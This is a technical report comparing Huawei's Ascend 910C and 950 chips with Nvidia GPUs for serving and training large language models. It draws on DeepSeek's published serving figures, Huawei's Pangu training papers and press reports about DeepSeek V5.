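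Only the 1-billion-parameter model allows a direct comparison between the chips. The agents raised its MFU by 15% on Ascend but by only 5% on the H100 (from 48.5% to 50.8%), so Ascend's MFU rose from 83% of the H100's to 91%. The H100 probably gained less because Nvidia's software had less room for improvement. But a larger mixture-of-experts model gained almost 18% on the H100, so even Nvidia's software can be improved substantially when a model doesn't suit it. A higher MFU on Ascend also doesn't reduce the H100's hardware advantage.

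Cheaper coding can still weaken lock-in to Nvidia even if AI lowers the cost of programming for both CUDA and Ascend. A developer with working CUDA code has already paid for it, so cheaper CUDA programming doesn't recover that cost, but cheaper Ascend programming lowers the cost of switching. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on a $900,000 port that would otherwise pay for itself at 225 chips, the port would pay for itself at about 23 chips. This helps only where Ascend is cheaper to run, and at the prices Epoch AI assumes, it isn't cheaper for work limited by arithmetic speed.

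Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips benefit whatever happens to Nvidia's software, because a rise in MFU from 40.2% to 46.4% gives them 15% more training from the chips they already own. They don't need American AI models to get such gains, since DeepSeek's V4 and GLM-5.2 wrote some of the working code in these studies.

AI-written kernels may matter most in the first weeks after a new model comes out. AMD's hundredfold improvement on DeepSeek V4 came almost entirely from replacing generic PyTorch code with proper kernels, and a kernel doesn't have to run close to the hardware's limit to be much faster than generic code. Wen and colleagues tried their system on two operations from mHC, a scheme DeepSeek had recently proposed for connecting a model's layers. The system produced correct kernels for both in a single pass, and they ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as eager PyTorch.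 An experienced Ascend developer, working with a language model, then raised those speedups to 15.9 and 7.2 times in less than a day.

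## How well Ascend serves large models

An Ascend 950DT takes at least 10 milliseconds to read 40 GB of model weights, because its memory delivers 4 TB per second. If a model needs all 40 GB for each new token, a single user can get at most 100 tokens per second. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 TB per second, so the same read takes at least 25 milliseconds and the limit falls to 40 tokens per second. 聯合新聞網's *華為Atlas 350加速卡亮相* gives a bandwidth of 1.4 TB per second for the Atlas 350, the first 950PR card on sale. At that speed, the read takes about 29 milliseconds.

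Slower memory hardly affects prefill. In FP8, 40 GB holds 40 billion weights, and each token needs two operations per weight, so a 4,000-token prompt needs 320 trillion operations. At their peak rates, the 950PR would take 348 milliseconds and the 950DT 309, and either chip can read the weights in that time. The cheaper 950PR is therefore about 13% slower at prefill but takes two and a half times as long to decode. Fast memory on a prefill chip would sit idle most of the time, and Huawei has too little of it to waste, so it sells a separate chip for each stage. The prefill chip then has to send the user's KV cache to a decode chip, which takes half a millisecond for a 0.5 GB cache at the 950's rated link speed of 1 TB per second in each direction.

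Huawei advertised the Atlas 350 as having 2.87 times the computing power of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That is relevant to prefill, but the H20 should be well ahead in decode because its memory bandwidth is commonly quoted as 4 TB per second.

Batching raises the 950DT's total limit because users share each reading of the weights. Ignoring KV caches, the limit with 64 users is 6,400 tokens per second, and each user still gets 100. But if each user's KV cache takes up 0.5 GB, the chip must also read 32 GB of caches at each step, which then takes 18 milliseconds instead of 10. The total drops to about 3,600 tokens per second, or 56 per user. More users would raise the total, but it would stay below 8,000 because the chip can read only 8,000 such caches in a second. The chip would run out of memory long before the total approached that limit, since the 144 GB version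 has room for only 208 of these caches beside the weights, and the 96 GB version has room for 112.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

Expert parallelism lets an operator make up for slow memory with more chips. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 640 GB of expert weights, and a large batch uses every expert. If the operator spreads the weights over 16 Ascend 950DT chips, each chip holds 40 GB and takes 10 milliseconds to read it. With 64 chips, each holds 10 GB and takes 2.5 milliseconds. Nvidia's B300 has twice the bandwidth, so 32 of the Ascend chips would match the reading time of 16 B300s.

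Wider groups also leave more memory for KV caches and send more tokens to each expert. With 64 users per chip and 8 of 256 experts active per token, each expert gets about 32 tokens per step in the 16-chip group and 128 in the 64-chip group, so the 64-chip group does four times as much arithmetic for each weight it reads.

A wider group also spends more time on communication. A model with 60 expert layers sends its tokens out and back 60 times per step, for a total of 120 exchanges. If widening the group added 50 microseconds to each exchange (an invented figure), each step would spend 6 more milliseconds on communication, cancelling most of the 7.5 saved on reading. The chips also have to wait for the slowest one, so a single heavily used expert can delay the whole group.

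Shan and colleagues report a claim in DeepSeek's V4 paper that a new kernel could, in theory, run V4 Flash's expert layers 1.92 times as fast as a simple version. The simple version must therefore spend nearly half its time on communication. The new kernel splits the experts into waves, so that it can transfer tokens for some experts while others compute. Huawei's serving system overlaps the processing of two small batches for the same reason.

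Epoch AI thinks the Ascend's slower links may matter less for serving large models than they seem to. According to Huawei, 96% of the messages in wide expert parallelism are two bytes long, so speed depends more on how quickly a chip handles messages than on the link's bandwidth. But the tokens themselves take up several kilobytes each, so they probably account for most of the data sent, even though they make up a small share of the messages.

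DeepSeek explains in its deployment guide that once memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck, widening the group of chips only adds communication and waiting, according to *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a 钛媒体 contributor's analysis of DeepSeek's published charts. In DeepSeek's decode tests, 64-chip groups beat 8-chip groups at every point. For prefill, DeepSeek uses groups of only 2 to 8 chips, because a batch of prompts already gives each expert plenty of tokens.

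### Huawei's supernodes and Nvidia's rack

The table compares Huawei's two supernode designs with Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Each combined figure is the single-chip rating multiplied by the number of chips, and the rating used for the 950DT is that of its top version.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950, full design | Nvidia NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 Ascend 910C | 8,192 Ascend 950DT | 72 B300 |
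| Link per chip, one direction | 0.4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Can all chips send at full speed at once? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 32,768 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Combined BF16 arithmetic | 289 PFLOPS | about 4,480 PFLOPS | about 160 PFLOPS |

The CloudMatrix 384 uses more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia rack to get about twice the memory bandwidth and 1.8 times the arithmetic throughput. It also fills 16 racks instead of one. Epoch AI notes that large systems like this need more switches and optical parts, which use power and break down.

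The full Atlas 950 has too many chips for a network to connect every pair at full speed. Huawei's design joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Epoch AI says the 1 TB per second in the table is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Transfers to distant chips may be slower because the routes can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the machine's bisection bandwidth, which is the total capacity between its two halves, so outsiders can't tell how serious the congestion would be. Nvidia's design also has a weak point, since the speed per chip drops from 0.9 to 0.1 TB per second once data leaves the rack.

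For serving, the Atlas 950's uneven network may not matter much. A 64-chip group fits in one of its racks, and the operator can fill the other racks with copies of the same model. But a 64-chip group also fits in Nvidia's rack, so Huawei's larger machine has no size advantage for a model served this way. Its size would help with a model whose experts need hundreds of chips.

### DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix 384

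The 60% figure in Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% Nvidia H100 inference performance* (February 2025) still circulates, but it is out of date. It compares one chip with another and predates the supernodes. Huawei published results for a whole supernode later that year, and DeepSeek has since moved on to the 950.

In June 2025, Zuo and colleagues reported serving DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on a CloudMatrix 384 supernode. For decode, they spread the experts over 320 dies (160 chips), one per die. They divided the machine into separate pools for prefill, decode and stored KV caches. Every chip could fetch a stored cache at the same speed, so the scheduler could send a request to any free chip, not just the one that had handled the earlier part of the conversation.

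In prefill, each chip processed 6,688 tokens per second with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second while keeping the time per token under 50 milliseconds. That works out to about 97 users per chip, each getting at least 20 tokens per second. When Zuo and colleagues tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell 72%, to 538 tokens per second, or about eight users per chip. They ran the model in 8-bit integers, and its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

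Zuo and colleagues also claim higher efficiency for the 910C than published results show for Nvidia's H100 and H800 (a version of the H100 for China). They measure efficiency as tokens per second for each TFLOPS of rated arithmetic, and report 4.45 in prefill and 1.29 in decode. Like MFU, this measure can favour a slower chip. Their figures imply a rating of about 1,500 TFLOPS for the 910C, compared with 1,979 for the H100. An H100 that scored 1.1 in decode would therefore look less efficient than the 910C but produce more tokens per second. The measure also favours the 910C in decode because the chip has about a quarter more memory bandwidth per TFLOPS than the H100.

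Huawei's engineers took these measurements on the company's own machine, and its executives have quoted higher figures. Zhang Ping'an, chief executive of Huawei Cloud, claimed 2,400 tokens per second per card at 50 milliseconds, three times the H20's output, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為嗆聲 雲算力超車輝達…生產效率達H20晶片的三倍*. The H20 is a weak comparison for large batches because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to comply with US rules.

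Nvidia's newer racks have much higher throughput per chip than the CloudMatrix 384. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists 486,141 tokens per second for R1 on 72 GB200 chips, or 6,752 per chip. That is about three and a half times Huawei's decode figure, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts and speed requirements.

### DeepSeek V4 on release day

When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only Nvidia's software could run them properly from the first day. Shan and colleagues found that when V4 was released in April 2026, Huawei's software could do so too, but AMD's couldn't. They also report that Huawei chips have handled part of DeepSeek's own paid service since V4's release.

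The evidence offered for the quality of the Ascend software is a recording of three decode steps of V4 Flash on 16 Ascend 950DTs. It shows operations running in parallel wherever the model allows. For example, V4 has a shared expert that every token passes through, and its calculation adds no time because it finishes while the chips are still working on the other experts. The recording shows how well the software keeps the chips busy, but it doesn't show how many tokens they produce compared with Nvidia chips. It also isn't a fully independent test, because Huawei is credited as a source for it.

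Huawei's own V4 benchmarks are unusual because they report the time per decode step instead of the time per token. With multi-token prediction, the model may keep more than one token per step, and how many depends on the text. Users therefore have to divide the step time by the number of tokens they expect to keep. A 20-millisecond step works out to 8 milliseconds per token if the model keeps an average of 2.5 tokens, or about 13 if it keeps 1.5. Shan and colleagues consider this an elegant solution, because it prevents an optimistic guess rate from misleading anyone.

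V4's design also suits a chip with limited memory. One of its two kinds of attention merges the KV-cache entries of every 128 tokens into one in the Pro version, and the other merges those of every four. Shan and colleagues put the overall reduction in cache size at 50-fold for a text of a million tokens. Smaller caches let a chip serve more users at once and take less time to read. Nvidia's chips benefit as well, but they already had more memory and bandwidth.

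DeepSeek had working software for Ascend chips but lacked capacity because Ascend 950 systems were in short supply. Huawei said its whole supernode line was "fully adapted" to V4, but DeepSeek warned that throughput would be limited until the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

### DeepInfer in production

DeepSeek first released its inference framework, DeepInfer, in October 2026. DeepSeek said a single cluster running it handled 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*. The October release supported Ascend, but DeepSeek had published speed tests only for Nvidia chips, as ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* points out.

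DeepSeek released its production code for Ascend on 1 December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). With the code, DeepSeek published figures from live service at peak demand that afternoon, next to those of an unnamed competitor. 杨 reports that the industry generally takes the competitor to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
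|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms |
| Output speed for each user | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

At 138 tokens per second, answers appear far faster than anyone can read them, and users would barely notice the extra wait of 72 milliseconds.

However, caching does a lot to shorten the wait. The average input was 98,000 tokens, according to IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速*. But 97.2% of input tokens were already in the KV cache from earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,700 new tokens per request. DeepSeek's charts show a 950DT handling roughly 30,000 tokens per second in prefill. At that rate, one card would take about a tenth of a second to process 2,700 tokens and more than three seconds to process all 98,000. A service with few repeated prompts would do much worse on the same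 chips.

The machine behind these figures is also far smaller than Huawei's largest designs. DeepSeek calls it the 950DT-PC16 UBL128, which is probably the 128-chip supernode that, according to Mynavi News, the two companies were tuning in October. It is evidence that Ascend can serve a large model commercially at that size, but it doesn't show how an 8,192-chip machine would perform.

### What the revenue figure means

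The 118 yuan is revenue, not profit. It is calculated from a busy afternoon's output at DeepSeek's lowest prices, and it would fall if the cards were less busy. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* says that DeepSeek can recover its spending on Ascend hardware about as fast as on Nvidia's. But 杨 notes that outsiders can't compare the two platforms' profitability because DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what it pays for chips, electricity and maintenance.

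At assumed prices, the competitor earns roughly 1.35 times as much per dollar spent on chips as the 950DT, compared with 2.7 times as much per chip. Global Times converts the 950DT's hourly 118 yuan to $17.60, so the competitor's 318.1 yuan is about $47. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and the competitor costs $40,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the B300, each $1,000 of chips earns $0.88 an hour for the 950DT and $1.19 for the competitor. The two would be level if the 950DT cost $14,800, or if the competitor cost $54,000, which a Chinese buyer may well have to pay for a restricted chip. These estimates exclude electricity and the rest of the server.

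### How the gap depends on the number of users

DeepSeek also published charts of decode speed at different loads. A contributor to 钛媒体 estimated the figures below from those charts by eye. Both chips ran in groups of 64, with a context of about 130,000 tokens and the same assumptions about guessed tokens. Speed per user is total speed divided by the number of users.

| Users per card | 950DT, total tokens/s | B200, total tokens/s | 950DT as share of B200 | 950DT, per user | B200, per user |
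|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 212 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

A 钛媒体 contributor concludes that how far Ascend lags depends on how many users each card serves. The 950DT nearly matches the B200 at eight users per card but falls to about a third of the B200's output at 256. He estimates that DeepSeek serves around 64 users per Ascend card, because that load gives a speed close to the 138 tokens per second of its live service.

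But this comparison makes the 950DT look closer to the B200 than it is, because at each load the B200's users also get faster answers. An operator usually decides how fast answers should be and then adds users until the speed drops to that level. With 64 users, the 950DT gives each of them 131 tokens per second, or about 8,400 per second in total. A B200 could serve well over 128 users at that speed, producing about 26,500 tokens per second. Linear interpolation between the other points in the table gives much the same result. At equal speeds per user, the 950DT produces 30 to 33% of the B200's output, whether that speed is high or low. TecnoAndroid's figure of about 30% at 212 tokens per second per user agrees with this.

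A third of the B200's decode performance is about what one would expect from the hardware. The 950DT has half of the B200's memory bandwidth and roughly a fifth of its FP8 arithmetic speed, and decode performance depends on both. If Huawei's CANN software still left most of the chip's capacity unused, the 950DT's performance should be below both ratios. For this one model, tuned by DeepSeek's own engineers, most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from the chip rather than from CANN.

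Prefill results are similar. In 钛媒体's readings, the 950DT handles 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second, 36 to 38% of the B200's rate at every batch size. TecnoAndroid reports 26,030 for the 950DT and 77,740 for the B200, or 33%. Both shares are well above the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds, so the B200 must be leaving much of its arithmetic capacity unused. V4.1 Flash also has a shortcut that should help a chip with slow arithmetic. According to ServerNews, only the last 128 tokens of a prompt pass through part of the model again, which nearly halves prefill work.

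Software has improved the 950DT's results quickly. TecnoAndroid reports that when DeepSeek widened its expert groups from 32 chips to 64, decode output per card rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second and time per token fell slightly. DeepSeek had also updated its communication and attention kernels in late November, so the wider groups account for only part of the gain.

### What outsiders can reproduce

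DeepSeek's published code covers only offline inference and the core functions of a large service, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. An operator still has to supply a KV-cache system, load balancing and the separation of prefill from decode. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek withheld its cache and load-balancing code because it is closely tied to the company's internal systems. This omission is serious for anyone hoping to match DeepSeek's waiting times or revenue, because 97.2% of input comes from the cache.

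The recommended scale is also beyond most small teams. ServerNews reports that the smallest efficient set-up uses 128 chips, half for prefill and half for decode. At $20,000 each, 128 Ascend 950DTs would cost about $2.6 million. The code supports only V4.1 Flash, so a team that serves another company's model has to adapt the framework first.

The main figures for Ascend's serving speed come from Huawei, which sells the chips, or DeepSeek, its closest partner. Shan and colleagues said in June that they had Huawei's numbers for V4 and would publish a like-for-like comparison with the H200 and B200. In October Shan and Patel tested the 950PR's arithmetic and memory, but the promised serving comparison doesn't seem to have appeared, so independent evidence of that kind is still missing. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reports that Chinese media, comparing DeepSeek's figures with Nvidia's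 published tests, place the 950DT slightly above the H200. That ranking is plausible, but the tests were run under different conditions. DeepInfer can't be used to check it, because it doesn't run on the H200's generation of chips. It does run on both the B200 and the 950DT, so anyone with enough of each could check DeepSeek's comparison.

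## Whether frontier models can be trained on Ascend

Huawei has trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so large models can be trained on them. To match the size and training speed of the largest American models, a developer would need tens of thousands of chips working together for months. No developer has publicly documented such a run on Ascend. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Ascend in 2025 and failed. It plans to try again with its next flagship, V5, and may already have started.

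### What training demands beyond serving

A large service runs many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. If a chip breaks, its group stops and the other groups serve its users. In pre-training, all the chips work on one model, and none can start the next step until all have shared their results from the last one, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. The developer has to replace it, reload the last saved copy of the weights and repeat the work done since.

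This problem grows with the number of chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 6,000 chips would stop roughly every eight hours, and a run on 100,000 chips every half hour. Suppose each stop requires 5 minutes of repeated work and 10 minutes to restart (invented figures). The smaller run would lose about 3% of its time and the larger one more than a third. A developer can therefore train successfully on 6,000 chips and still lack the recovery software needed for 100,000.

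Training also needs more communication than serving. Both send tokens between the chips that hold a model's experts, but training does this in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Chips that worked on different text must then combine their corrections to the weights. One slow link can delay the whole cluster. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes a model trained on 13 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million and later 16 million. That is about 2.6 million steps, each of which requires these exchanges.

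Rounding errors matter more too, because they carry over into every later step. Developers watch for sudden jumps in the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. The loss sometimes recovers by itself, but if it keeps climbing, the developer has to work out whether the data, the model's design or the chip caused the problem.

### Huawei's 718-billion-parameter model

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes the largest documented training run by Huawei's Pangu Team, which designed the model to fit the Ascend 910B. The team built a simulator that estimates a model's speed on the chip from the chip's arithmetic, memory and link speeds, and used it to compare about 10,000 designs. The chosen design has 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, and represents each token with 7,680 numbers. In the simulation, it trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical design with 66 layers. Its main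 dimensions are multiples of 256, so they divide evenly into the 16×16 blocks that the chip's Cube core multiplies.

The simulator underestimated times by about 10%. It predicted 3.03 seconds for a test on 128 chips that took 3.40, and 15.49 seconds for a step of the full model that took 17.20. Since the two errors are similar in size and direction, they probably don't change the ranking of the designs much. A developer who brings a model designed for Nvidia chips to Ascend shouldn't expect Pangu's efficiency.

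The team divided the layers into 16 stages, like stations on an assembly line, and had eight chips share the work of each stage. Later stages sit idle until the first batch reaches them, and earlier ones sit idle at the end. The standard formula for this waste is:

Idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (batches × chunks per stage + stages − 1)

With 16 stages and 64 small batches, the chips are idle 19% of the time. The team cut this to 10.5% by splitting each stage's layers into two chunks, so that a batch passes through the line twice in shorter visits. (The paper reports the percentages, and 64 is the number of batches that fits them.)

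The team spread each layer's 256 experts over 32 chips in four servers, which caused a different problem because links between servers are much slower than links within one. By the paper's formulas, the simplest method of exchange would send 32 units of data between servers, a direct exchange between chips would send eight, and Huawei's method sends three. Huawei's method copies each token once to each of the other three servers and then distributes it over the fast links inside. The software also runs one batch's forward pass alongside another's backward pass, so 95% of the communication takes place during computation.

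The paper reports four main improvements as cumulative gains. The table converts them into the MFU after each change.

| Change | MFU afterwards | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | |
| Recalculate fewer intermediate results and move some to the server's memory | 21.9% | 15.8% |
| Overlap communication with calculation | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| Stop the servers' processors from delaying the chips | 28.2% | 16.0% |
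| Fuse small operations into larger kernels | 30.0% | 6.4% |

The largest gain came from reducing delays in the ordinary processors that send work to the AI chips. When one of these processors is late, its chips sit idle and the rest of the cluster has to wait for them. The team tied programs to particular processor cores and removed operations that forced the processor and the chip to wait for each other. Fused kernels added the least, though the gains might have been different if the team had made the changes in another order. Fast kernels like those DeepSeek released in September 2026 therefore solve only part of the training problem.

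Load balancing separately raised MFU by a relative 10%, according to the paper. The software predicts which experts will be busy and moves them between chips, which can reduce the imbalance by 80 to 90%. The team rejected the easier option of gaining speed by letting overloaded experts skip some of their tokens. At the limit the team chose, the 718-billion-parameter model would have dropped about 8% of tokens, and a smaller test model learned less well when it dropped tokens.

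### How fast the Pangu runs were

Pangu Ultra MoE trained on 6,144 chips at 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. At that speed, 13 trillion tokens would take 103 days. The reported figures are consistent with one another, because multiplying the speed by the step time gives about 25 million tokens per step, which is what that many chips would process with the team's settings and sequences of 4,096 tokens. This makes a careless or inflated speed figure less likely, but it doesn't replace an independent test.

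The reported MFU of 30% is harder to interpret. At six operations per token for each of the 39 billion parameters in use, each chip did about 56 TFLOPS of useful work. The Pangu Pro paper rates its chips at 256 TFLOPS. If Pangu Ultra MoE used the same chips, its MFU by this rule would be 22%. The team probably also counted operations that the rule leaves out, such as those for comparing tokens in attention, so small differences in MFU between papers mean little.

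Tokens per second is a better basis for comparison. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 180,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, almost as many as Pangu, so each H800 trained a similar model more than six times as fast as each Ascend chip. The H800's BF16 rating is nearly four times the Ascend chip's 256 TFLOPS. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from DeepSeek's use of FP8, which that generation of Ascend lacks, and from better software.

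In Huawei's comparison with DeepSeek-R1, the finished model scored 81.3% to R1's 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and 83.5% to R1's 84.0% on a broad knowledge test. So in 2025 Huawei could use Ascend chips to train a model about as capable as one of China's best, when it designed the model and ran the cluster itself.

Pangu Pro MoE is smaller, with 72 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Huawei pre-trained it on roughly 4,000 chips. Its 64 experts form eight groups, and each token uses one expert from each group, so chips that hold different groups always get equal work. Huawei also divided the model among the chips differently, fused more operations and improved the overlap of communication with calculation. Together these changes raised MFU by 35% in relative terms, but the paper gives no starting point, so the rise could have been from 20% to 27% or from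 30% to about 40%. If the final MFU was 30%, the 13-trillion-token run took about 47 days.

An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed in July 2025 that Pangu Pro's weights were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied that it had based the model on another company's model. If the claim were true, Pangu Pro would be weaker evidence of training from scratch on Ascend, but the speed measurements for the larger model would still be valid.

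### DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after the success of its R1 model. DeepSeek tried to train the successor, R2, on Huawei's chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable and had slow links and inferior software.

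These accounts come from unnamed people, but they are hard to dismiss. DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers, and it had Huawei's help. Huawei reported success with its Pangu model in the same year, and both reports can be true. Huawei could choose a model that suited its chips and change any layer of the software, while DeepSeek had to move methods it had developed on Nvidia hardware to Ascend.

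Two of the three complaints are less serious now. The 950DT's links are about two and a half times as fast as the 910C's, and DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a fast Ascend version. Stability is harder to judge from outside. That would require failure rates and recovery times from a long training run, which kernel benchmarks don't measure.

### Claims about training since then

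Huawei says that Ascend chips were used for part of the training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. "Part" could mean a short round of post-training or most of the pre-training, and Huawei has an interest in the claim because it sells the chips. Since DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Nvidia chips, a smaller role for Ascend seems more likely.

James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports a claim that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs carried out full-parameter post-training of the larger V4, which can adjust all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. That is about 26 TB for 1.6 trillion parameters, and 1,000 of these chips have 128 TB in total. The job therefore fits in memory, but only if the software can split the model across hundreds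 of chips and keep them synchronised, so the run is a real test of that software.

Post-training is still much easier than pre-training, because it usually involves far less data and starts from a model that already works. The claim that Huawei chips refined a DeepSeek model comes from the government of Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. Feng (2026) reported it in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, alongside the judgement that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training.

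Huawei has also said that developers have natively pre-trained more than 40 models on Ascend, meaning that they trained the models on its chips from the start instead of moving them there later. This count is weak evidence of scale, since a model with one billion parameters adds as much to it as a model with a trillion.

Some developers outside Huawei also report training models on Ascend. The strongest claim comes from China Telecom, which says it trained its TeleChat3 models entirely on Ascend. The largest has more than a trillion parameters. However, China Telecom is state-owned and helps run Huawei-based computing centres. Zhipu, a private Chinese developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend, but image generators of that size need much less computing than a frontier language model. The AI-written training system that He and colleagues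 tested completed the last part of MiniCPM5's pre-training, but on only 32 chips.

So Huawei isn't the only company that can pre-train a model on Ascend, but China's leading laboratories had mostly chosen not to. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in the report carried by the Hindustan Times, that the laboratories still relied on Nvidia to build their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stages.

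### Whether V5 is already training on Ascend

The reports about V5 disagree on whether training has begun:

| Date in 2026 | Report | What it says about DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | The Information | Intends to start training on the 950DT by the end of 2026 |
| 3 November | STAR Market Daily | Plans to pre-train V5 on Ascend |
| 4 November | DIGITIMES | Plans to use the Ascend 950, with full training possibly in 2027 |
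| About 20 November | Wall Street Journal | "Has been training" V5 on Ascend |

Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) relays the October report, which also said that Huawei engineers were working in DeepSeek's offices. 聯合新聞網 added that the 950DT was still in testing and that pre-training would begin at the end of the year at the earliest. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says that the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily cited several industry sources for the plan. The newspaper referred specifically to pre-training, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026). The 2027 date comes from Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). The Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the matter, and DeepSeek didn't respond to its request for comment.

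DeepSeek may have started training between 4 November and about 20 November. Alternatively, the Journal's sources may have counted trial runs as training, while the other reports meant the main pre-training run. The Journal mentions Ascend without specifying the chip model, so the work may also have begun on older chips.

The supply of chips suggests that any 950DT run in November was small. In September Huawei and China Telecom opened a 950DT cluster in Shanghai with room for up to 1,024 chips, according to ServerNews. DeepSeek wants far more, at least 160,000, for its site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* (2026), a weaker source, said in December that the 950DT supernodes meant for training were still in testing. It expected large shipments at the end of the year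 or early in 2027.

DeepSeek was clearly short of computing capacity. From mid-November it limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, and the Journal's sources said it was moving capacity to training. The most plausible reading is that V5 work on Ascend was under way by late November, and that the main run had just begun or was still to come. V5 hadn't appeared by early December.

DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer on 1 December doesn't show whether frontier models can be trained on Ascend, because the code only serves finished models. The commentator Huang Haifeng nevertheless presented it as an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips" in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The Journal's sources said that a successful V5 would show what Chinese chips can do if DeepSeek trained it mainly on them, and that a run that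 used Nvidia chips for the hardest stages would show much less.

### How long a frontier-sized run would take

The time that a training run takes depends on its size and on the useful speed of the chips:

Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × MFU)

The table covers a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. It assumes an MFU of 30% for Ascend, which Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, and 40% for Nvidia, which is within the 38 to 43% range Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model. Nobody outside Huawei and its partners knows what MFU 100,000 Ascend 950DTs would reach.

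| Chips | Format | Peak per chip | Assumed MFU | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Ascend 950DT | BF16 | 547 TFLOPS | 30% | 353 |
| 100,000 Ascend 950DT | BF16 | 547 TFLOPS | 40% | 264 |
| 160,000 Ascend 950DT | BF16 | 547 TFLOPS | 30% | 220 |
| 105,000 Ascend 910C | BF16 | 750 TFLOPS | 30% | 245 |
| 100,000 Nvidia H100 | BF16 | 989 TFLOPS | 40% | 146 |
| 100,000 Nvidia B300 | BF16 | 2,250 TFLOPS | 40% | 64 |

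The 950DT takes 2.4 times as long as the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Most of the gap comes from the hardware, since the H100's rated speed is 1.8 times as high. The assumed difference in MFU accounts for the other factor of 1.3. If Huawei's software became as efficient as Nvidia's, the run would still take 264 days. To finish in 146 days at an MFU of 30%, a developer would need about 241,000 Ascend 950DTs.

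The 910C row is based on Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates holds about 105,000 of these chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio*. In theory, China already has enough Ascend chips in one place to complete a training run of this size in about eight months. But Huawei would have to give all of them to one developer, and the software would have to keep them working together.

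The Ascend figures are probably optimistic. They use the rating of the top 950DT, but the systems on Huawei's product pages have 78 to 89% of its 4-bit speed. If their BF16 speed is lower by the same proportion, the run would take 400 to 450 days instead of 353. The figures also leave out time lost to breakdowns and go far beyond the published evidence. Huawei's Pangu cluster, at its measured speed, would take 46 years to finish the same run, because 100,000 Ascend 950DTs at 30% utilization would do about 48 times as much useful work per second.

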